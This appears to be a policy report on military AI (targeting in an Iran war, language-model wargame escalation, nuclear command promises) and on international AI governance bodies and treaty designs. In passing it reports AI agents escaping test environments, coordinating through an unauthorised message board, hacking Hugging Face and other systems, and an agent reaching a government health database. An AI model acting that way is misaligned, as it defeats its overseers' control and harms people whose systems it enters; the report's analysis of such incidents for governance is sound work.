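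AI may also make errors in choosing targets or detecting attacks. Nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train and test warning systems on simulations, which may leave out problems that would arise in a real attack.

Finally, a government may fear that a rival's lead in AI will become decisive, and prefer to fight before it does. Such fears need not lead to war. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China could test a bomb, but decided against it. A lead in AI is harder to measure than a stock of missiles, though, so a worried government could easily overestimate it.

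### Why restraint is harder than a standard

A state gains little by leaving a shared standard, but it may gain a lot by breaking a promise of mutual restraint. If two armies agree that a human must approve every drone strike, the one that secretly cheats can strike faster, and the honest one may lose battles.

Restraint in using AI is easier with nuclear weapons. No government wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake, so each has a selfish reason to keep a human in charge, even if it doesn't trust its rivals to do the same.

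### AI targeting in recent wars

The United States used AI to find targets in its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Its Maven Smart System combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted messages, then suggests what to attack and with which weapons. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Israel had already used AI to suggest targets in Gaza, and Ukraine had used it to combine battlefield data. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* suggests that what was new in Iran was the scale and pace of the strikes.

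On the first day, a missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. American investigators found that American forces were responsible. The building had once belonged to a military base. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the building had changed, but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report.

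People familiar with the campaign told Semafor that human intelligence work was at fault (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Klare also describes a preliminary military assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. AI probably did not cause the original mistake, but a fast system can act on old mistakes before anyone finds them. If 1% of the records behind 13,000 strikes were out of date, an army would hit 130 wrong targets.

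It is also hard to find out how much people check what AI suggests. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) repeats reports that Israeli officers sometimes spent just 20 seconds on a target AI had suggested. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think that early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

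Kahn and colleagues also tested whether future officers trust AI too much. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within 7 or 10 seconds. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. When the AI was wrong on the easier tasks, cadets followed its advice an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

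Training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot show this, and the public had taken the test three years earlier. The cadets were also not under fire. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, and rejecting correct advice can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after rejecting their computer's correct identification of it as civilian.

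### Language models in wargames

In the best-known early experiment, from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play eight invented countries through 14-day crises. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of this with a small open-weight model. Adding fewer than 50 words that told the model to think about de-escalation cut its average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. They concluded that calls to restrict off-the-shelf models in national security are premature. But they tested only one model, and did not measure whether the countries that escalated less still achieved their aims. A similarly short instruction could presumably make a model more aggressive.

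Newer models are not reliably more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Each model used battlefield nuclear weapons or more powerful ones in 64% to 86% of its games. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a simulated accident made its choice more extreme.

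No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not explain the whole increase.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models single questions in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* and got much less aggressive answers. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios in many versions, and asked each version five times. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, though the models threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

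GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the difference cannot come only from the choice of models. The length of the games explains some of it. Games averaged roughly 16 turns, and a player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of games that long. That is still far below Payne's figures, so competing against an escalating opponent probably made the models more aggressive.

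The models' inconsistency may be a bigger practical problem than their average aggression. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, all five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time. On 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

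Neither study included human players for comparison, and companies have since released stronger models. A wargame also cannot show what a government would do with a model's advice. The results are a good reason not to let these models make nuclear decisions, but a weaker reason to ban them from helping staff make plans or summarise reports.

### Promises on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. All of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have now made some promise of this kind, according to Jensen and colleagues.

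These promises cover the final decision, but not necessarily the AI that detects an attack or drafts the president's options. A leader with six minutes to respond to a false warning is formally in control but offers little protection against a mistake. A more useful promise would also require people to confirm a warning with evidence from outside the AI system that produced it.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

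The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, has been the main forum for discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years. Its 128 members decide by consensus, as in the talks on biological weapons.

At their conference in November 2026, a clear majority of states at first backed negotiations on a binding protocol. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened overnight. At about 2:00 on the last morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to those words. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

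Experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. Three days after the conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council, as Xinhua reported, that states should urgently start negotiating a binding instrument, which is essentially what the conference had failed to agree on.

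Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could write one elsewhere, as other governments did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, but it made landmines less acceptable and many members destroyed their stocks. But in 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia. An autonomous weapons treaty without the main military powers could lose members for the same reason.

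### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

US President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the two leaders had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" and that no major operation should start without human involvement.

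The broad promise would cover a drone's choice of which truck to hit, while the narrow one might cover only the order to begin a campaign. Under that narrow reading, a drone could choose its own targets once a human had given the order. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean that a human studies the decision for an hour or approves it with one click.

The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). China's account said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). This could be a promise about weapons or about AI in general. A week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans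 in charge of military AI* (2026). The agreement is a useful sign that both leaders may accept the principle, but it gives their armed forces no definite rules to follow.

### Why software limits are hard to verify

Satellites can be used to count missile silos, but not to tell whether a drone needs human approval to fire. The same drone may be able to work either way, and an army could change the setting after inspectors left. Inspectors who studied the software might also learn how to fool it, so armies have a good reason to keep them out.

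Full access would not solve the problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody has a method to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Records could prove that an officer pressed a button, but not that the officer considered the evidence first.

### Hotlines, notification and declared policies

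Some measures work without inspection because each side wants the other to understand it correctly. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications line. If an autonomous boat strays into a rival's waters because of a fault, its owner has a strong reason to say so before the rival takes it for an attack. The rival may not believe the explanation, but it can at least ask the owner to recall the boat.

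States can also announce dangerous activities in advance. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. They could partly check these notices with their own satellites and radar. States could give similar notice of large exercises with autonomous ships and aircraft.

A declared policy, such as a rule that unmanned craft will not fire first, helps rivals predict what a country will do and gives its own officers something to train for, but it will not stop a government that intends to lie. Hotlines also fail if nobody answers, as when China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

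The two countries have since made some progress in writing. In September 2026, they announced the channel for AI accidents, a wider dialogue on AI, and a plan for their militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). They should finish the memorandum and have it explicitly cover accidents with autonomous weapons. This would do little to reduce the fear of a rival's lead, which depends on what the rival's AI can do.

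### The military case against limits

Speed can save soldiers' lives. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces in the Iran war, said that AI helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". A human may not have time to approve each shot at incoming missiles, and jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. AI might also protect civilians by noticing that a building thought to be naval has become a school. A country that obeyed a limit on military AI while its enemy cheated could lose a war.

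These are good arguments against banning all autonomy, but they are much weaker against narrower limits. A treaty could allow ships to shoot down missiles automatically and still ban autonomous weapons that target people. Russia is right that the laws of war already apply, but those laws do not specify how much human judgment an attack requires.

Speed also matters less for nuclear weapons. A country whose submarines can retaliate after an attack does not have to respond to a warning within minutes. It would lose that extra time to decide if AI made submarines easy to find, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe feared, so states have reason to protect that time while they still have it.

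Checking fixed targets such as buildings doesn't have to slow an army down much either. At the rate of the Iran campaign, giving every target an hour of human review would take about 43 officers working eight-hour shifts. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using Maven needed only 20 people to match the work of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. An army could assign a small share of the staff it saves to checking targets, whether or not its rivals do the same.

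## What international coordination on AI exists, and what has it achieved?

Governments have set up many bodies to discuss AI and a few to test it, but the European Union is the only international body that can demand information from the leading companies and fine them. These efforts are better judged by whether they have changed what any company or government does than by how many signatures a declaration has. A few have changed behavior, mostly through companies' voluntary promises or direct work between testers and a company.

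### Shared science

Two groups review AI research for governments. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which countries commissioned at the first AI summit, in Britain in November 2023. The other is a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, along with an annual meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel must present its findings at every Dialogue, but it cannot inspect companies or demand data from them.

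States created the UN's scientific panel on AI by consensus but did not all agree on its members. The General Assembly appointed the 40 scientists in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American opposition is a handicap because American companies hold much of the information the panel needs.

The panel also publishes short briefs, which may prove more useful to governments than its main report. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in September the panel described how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. This gave diplomats an independent account of a recent accident to refer to when the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI,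 on 23 September. It is hard to point to a government that has changed its rules because of either scientific group.

### Summits and declarations

The AI summits have no permanent staff, budget or powers, and each host chooses the agenda. At the first summit, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Later hosts gave more attention to investment and development. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025. Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the voluntary declaration from the New Delhi summit a year later.

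The summits' best result was a promise by 16 companies, made in Seoul in May 2024, to publish policies explaining which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would prevent them. Only three companies had such a policy before the summit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 by the end of 2025. Some of them would probably have published one anyway, and a company can rewrite its policy later, as Anthropic did with its threshold for new biological weapons. But California and the EU have since made similar policies compulsory for the largest developers, which was presumably easier once many of them already had one.

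Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Companies that did not sign can release models without waiting for outside tests, so the signatories may be reluctant to wait long themselves. The alerts are more promising, because a warning about a flaw is useful even if some developers never send one.

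Two weeks later, a special summit on AI safety in Barbados issued the Bridgetown Call to Action. It urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' ability to use and manage AI, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), but it does not oblige anyone to pay. Participants proposed regional pools of the chips that run AI and an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control.

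At the same summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. They could start with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, called international regulation little more than a "pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the goal.

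In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to coordinate development, rules and technical standards and to help poorer countries use AI. Li did not propose giving it power to inspect laboratories or block a dangerous model. It could still help countries that want affordable models and training. But Chinese and Western institutions could write incompatible standards, and poorer countries would then have to choose between them.

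### The Global Dialogue

Poorer countries have good reason to want their own forum. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body examined seven major AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles, the declaration from the first AI summit and the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention. Seven rich countries took part in all of them, and 118 countries took part in none.

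Most countries attended the Global Dialogue's first meeting, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a count of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. Even on the lower count, only about 30 UN members were absent, so at least about 88 of the 118 excluded countries must have attended.

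The Dialogue cannot make rules. Its first result was an 18-page summary by the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they found growing agreement that AI could help development if countries built up their own skills as well as gaining access to the technology, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills persist. Few governments would dispute either point. The co-chairs also wrote that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which are most of what a treaty would have to settle.

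*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! article by three legal scholars, found that speeches by the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI based on human rights law, while those by Japan, Türkiye and the main group of developing countries did not mention human rights. The speakers also made few suggestions about which forum should deal with threats to peace. The article argues that universal access to AI was the only common theme that might lead to commitments.

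The co-chairs of the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, are from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. They have the harder task of holding talks to agree "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI (Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). Governments will use these when they review the Global Digital Compact, a broad UN agreement on technology, in September 2027.

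### Testing institutes

Nine countries and the EU launched a network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member. In December 2025 the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

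The network cannot require companies to submit their models, and its members have very unequal resources. Britain's institute receives about £66 million a year, while the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American one in 2024. A smaller member may therefore depend on British or American tests and on companies' willingness to submit their models.

The members have run several joint tests. The first, in 2024, used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and showed that small differences in test setup could change the scores. This finding was useful because a country can hardly accept another's results if the same model might pass in one laboratory and fail in the other. Even with an agreed method, testing makes a model safer only if a developer acts on the results.

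Testing by national institutes has led a developer to fix security flaws. In 2025 the American institute found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer systems it was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. British testers sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, including some in its safeguards against biological misuse. These are some of the clearest improvements that government testing has produced, but they came from the institutes working directly with one company, which could have refused to take part.

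### Binding law

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the first binding treaty on AI. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and its signatories include the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan. Parties to the treaty must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they can choose how to deal with risks from private companies. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

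The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. It still didn't have enough at the start of 2026, well over a year after it opened for signature. Even once in force, it will rely on national courts and regulators, and a conference of its members will review progress. It has given governments a common text to work from, but no government has clearly given up a harmful use of AI because of it.

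The EU's AI Act is a much stronger tool, because it lets European officials regulate American and Chinese developers without a treaty. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many of them work on other matters.

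Most leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The code gives companies two days to send a first report if their model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first major test of the Commission's new powers. Both had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026), and the companies replied. On 4 December, Reuters repeated a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that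 month.

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these accidents because it exempts research and testing on a model before release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could answer that a test that involves breaking into other companies' computers no longer qualifies. The developers could reply that they never meant to test anything on those computers. If they won that argument, the EU could punish a company for selling an unsafe model but might have to rely on other laws for accidents during development.

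Nobody yet knows whether the threat of fines has made testing safer. But two American companies have had to explain their safety practices to a foreign regulator, which neither the UN nor the network of institutes could have required.

### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. They went further during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November.

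The White House announced the same two measures but used "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump prefers the new term for AI in general, because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The name therefore doesn't limit the channel to incidents with systems far beyond human ability. An incident with an ordinary hacking agent could presumably count too, but the governments should say so.

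The US and China have published few other details. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the Shenzhen summit, it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without an agreed threshold, an official who hears of an accident has to decide whether to embarrass a company at home by telling a rival government, and many would wait. Definitions and deadlines like those in the European code would make that decision easier.

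After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump said the two countries had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described an agreement on "minimum guardrails". In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The account does not mention guardrails, the dialogue or the incident channel, but it records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which could include AI. Trump opposes global AI regulation, as Euronews reported, so any guardrails will probably be narrow.

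Competition continued in the meantime. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips shortly before the summit, according to BigGo Finance, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would strain relations. The channel can still be useful, because two countries can warn each other about accidents while refusing to sell each other chips, much as the United States and the Soviet Union kept a hotline during an arms race.

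Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the American and Chinese governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis comes. Regular drills and reports of minor accidents would help build that habit, and would also show whether each government responds when the other contacts it. Other countries would still depend on what companies or the two governments chose to tell them. Australia, for example, has no part in the American–Chinese channel, and in September its prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

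### Which problems these bodies cover

The existing bodies cover the five groups of problems very unevenly.

| Problem | Who works on it | Most important gap |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | The EU requires the largest developers to assess it, and national institutes test for it | The United States and China have no common test or threshold |
| Cyberattacks | The EU, national institutes, the Paris Call and the US–China channel | Most countries have no guaranteed warning of an accident or access to defensive tools |
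| Economic disruption | The Global Dialogue and the Bridgetown Call discuss access, skills and computing power | Nobody has a duty to pay, and tax belongs to other negotiations |
| Manipulation and concentrated power | The Council of Europe's treaty and EU law | National security exceptions, and few members among the most repressive governments |
| Military instability | The US–China dialogue touches on it | The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and the European laws all leave out military AI |

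Regulators have the strongest powers over the risks of biological weapons and cyberattacks, where they can test a model or question its developer. Economic disruption is much discussed, but no strong international body deals with it. That does less harm, because help for displaced workers depends mainly on national governments. The gap in military AI is more serious because no country can control how carefully its rivals use the technology, and the separate talks on autonomous weapons have not filled this gap.

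### Does dialogue replace action?

At the General Assembly in September 2026, speakers brought up AI in 128 of 194 statements, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Critics doubt that this talk leads to action. At a meeting in Geneva organised partly by the Global Network Initiative, which promotes human rights in technology, participants concluded that international bodies had created forums for exchanging views but had not moved from "symbolic inclusion" to giving affected people real influence. In its statement to the Dialogue, the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress. A declaration can even delay action, because a politician gets credit for signing it without having to do anything that costs money or upsets a company.

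Defenders of the UN process reply that governments won't accept limits on AI until they agree about its dangers. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) adds that a forum open to every country gains legitimacy that smaller groups lack, though the same openness makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every country will accept. Ozone protection is a good precedent. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which mainly committed them to cooperate on research, and two years later they agreed to the limits in the Montreal Protocol.

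Climate change is a less encouraging precedent. Governments created a scientific panel in 1988, and it has given them a widely accepted account of the problem. Yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Shared evidence seems to lead to action faster when the remedy is cheap, as it was for the ozone layer.

For AI, the defence is most convincing on open questions, such as how many jobs AI will replace or how much it helps someone make a biological weapon. It is weaker where governments already know enough to act, for example by naming the people who will answer an incident line or requiring companies to screen DNA orders. A useful "common understanding" from the Dialogue's May 2027 meeting would name a specific duty and a date, such as reporting serious AI accidents to affected countries within a few days.

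## Which form of coordination fits which problem?

Most AI problems short of takeover need narrow agreements among the countries that matter for each problem. A single treaty or agency for all of AI would take longer to negotiate, and a country that objected to one part would have a reason to stay out. The main published designs differ in how much they would settle at once and how they would get countries to comply.

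### A framework convention

In a framework convention, governments first agree on goals and a way of negotiating, then add separate treaties, called protocols, on particular subjects. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) suggests nine possible protocols. A country could join one on access to AI and stay out of one on military use.

They would start with a protocol on public safety, which would sort AI systems by the danger they pose to the whole world:

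1. Negligible risk: no common rules.
2. Manageable risk: developers and users need a licence, which national authorities could issue under common standards.
3. Tolerable risk: only a joint international laboratory may develop or run the system.
4. Unacceptable risk: nobody may develop the system until better safety methods exist.

Someone has to estimate a system's risk before placing it in a tier, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that the methods for this are at an early stage. They mention nuclear power as a model, where regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. Nobody can yet measure AI risks nearly that precisely, and a limit for AI would also have to allow for the number of systems. If 100 AI systems each had a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in ten years would be almost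 10%.

The convention would need little verification because it would mostly set goals. The licences would require checks on developers and on companies that rent out computing power. Inspectors would have to know about every large data centre in the world to enforce the top two tiers. A government worried mainly about weapons and cyberattacks could get much of what it wants from the licences and leave the laboratory and the ban for later.

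### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would audit countries instead of companies. Each country's regulator would license domestic developers and large data centres. The organisation would check that the country's rules met a minimum standard and that the regulator enforced them. Certified countries would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell AI chips to those countries.

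A country might have to write these trade bans into its own law before it could be certified. This addresses the problem that governments often fail to carry out threats against each other, because a government would need political will to avoid punishing a country that cheats, rather than to punish it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a large market left the agreement, others might follow.

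Aviation already works much this way, with some success. In 2015 auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, found serious failings in Thailand's supervision of its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States downgraded the country's safety rating. Thailand set up a new regulator and rechecked its airlines. The UN agency lifted its warning in 2017, though the United States did not restore the rating until 2025.

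This kind of audit is less reliable for powerful countries. American regulators let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and other countries largely relied on the American approval. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. AI certification would depend heavily on American and Chinese regulators, which other countries would find hardest to challenge.

Trade restrictions would work better for physical goods, such as chips and DNA synthesizers, than for AI services, because officials can turn away an aircraft more easily than a piece of software. For example, a bank in a certified country might buy a service from a company that uses an uncertified model, without the bank or the regulator knowing.

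### Networks of regulators

Cooperation could also stay spread across many bodies, as it is now. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue that no single body could keep up with AI. They prefer a "network of networks" of governments, standards bodies, companies and researchers, in which some efforts overlap and the rest can continue if one fails. Their model is the internet, which has no central governing body. They concede that engineers had to add much of the internet's security and privacy protection later.

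The comparison with the internet is only partly convincing. A computer that ignores internet standards can't connect, so its owner has a reason to follow them, but a developer that skips a safety test can still sell its model. Networks therefore work well for writing common standards and comparing test methods, but poorly for getting anyone to accept a burdensome limit. They need only light verification, such as members repeating a sample of each other's tests.

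### When a small club is enough

A club of willing states can usually agree faster than the whole world. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The later round also covered new subjects such as services, so the number of countries explains only part of the delay.

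Suppose a club of countries is home to 90% of the companies that develop AI and 90% of those that sell synthetic DNA. If its members share reports of AI accidents, they may learn about roughly 90% of them, which is nearly as good as having every country in the club. Screening DNA orders with the same share of the market gives poor protection, because a determined attacker can choose to order from the other 10% of sellers.

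A club can sometimes influence outsiders by controlling something they need. In the Australia Group, about 40 countries coordinate export controls on materials and equipment for biological and chemical weapons, including some automated DNA-making machines. Members of such groups agree not to sell what another member has refused to sell. Australia Group members could refuse to supply machines and chemicals to DNA companies that don't screen orders. But China and Russia are not members, so some of these companies would find other suppliers.

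Clubs also tend to leave out poorer countries, which then have to accept standards they did not help write. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group that intends to admit others. Founding members should publish the conditions for joining at the start and pay for the help that poorer countries need to meet them.

### One central agency

Cihon and colleagues find two main advantages in a central body. It can have more influence, as the World Trade Organization does: negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with WTO rules. A central body also saves money, because governments and campaigners can send experts to one set of meetings instead of ten.

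Separate bodies can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase these down until 2016. Something similar happened with AI in June 2026, when American export controls cut off foreign organisations that were using Anthropic's models to find flaws in their software.

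Having several bodies also lets governments choose the one that suits them, which political scientists call forum shopping. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN body sympathetic to developing countries to a specialised one, and then into trade negotiations, where they had more power. But weaker parties can benefit too, as campaigners against landmines did by moving to a new forum.

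A central agency takes years to create and may be hard to change afterwards. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to take effect. A company that wants weaker rules also has only one body to lobby. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than scattered ones, because it might block better attempts.

A central agency would also need its own inspectors, who could miss violations, as nuclear inspectors did in Iraq. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium, partly at a site they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency drew up a new agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept it.

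AI inspectors would have the same problem with undeclared data centres. They could look for the largest ones by tracking chip sales and electricity use. But running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so they would have more trouble finding someone who used a stolen or downloaded copy. Limits on training are therefore easier to verify than limits on use.

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) find that, for AI with military uses, the only kind of multilateral agreement with a strong precedent is one that stops a technology from spreading and sets norms for its use, as with nuclear weapons. They know of no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They also consider giving one international organisation control of the most advanced AI. This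 would require less intrusive monitoring of everyone else, but it might weaken national sovereignty. It would also concentrate power, one of the harms governments are trying to prevent.

A strong central agency is not politically possible now. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned at the Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

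### The proposals to the Security Council

The scientists and company leaders who spoke at that meeting mostly asked for narrower measures. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their proposals:

- Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
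- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and how dangerous they are, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for warning governments and infrastructure operators about new threats.
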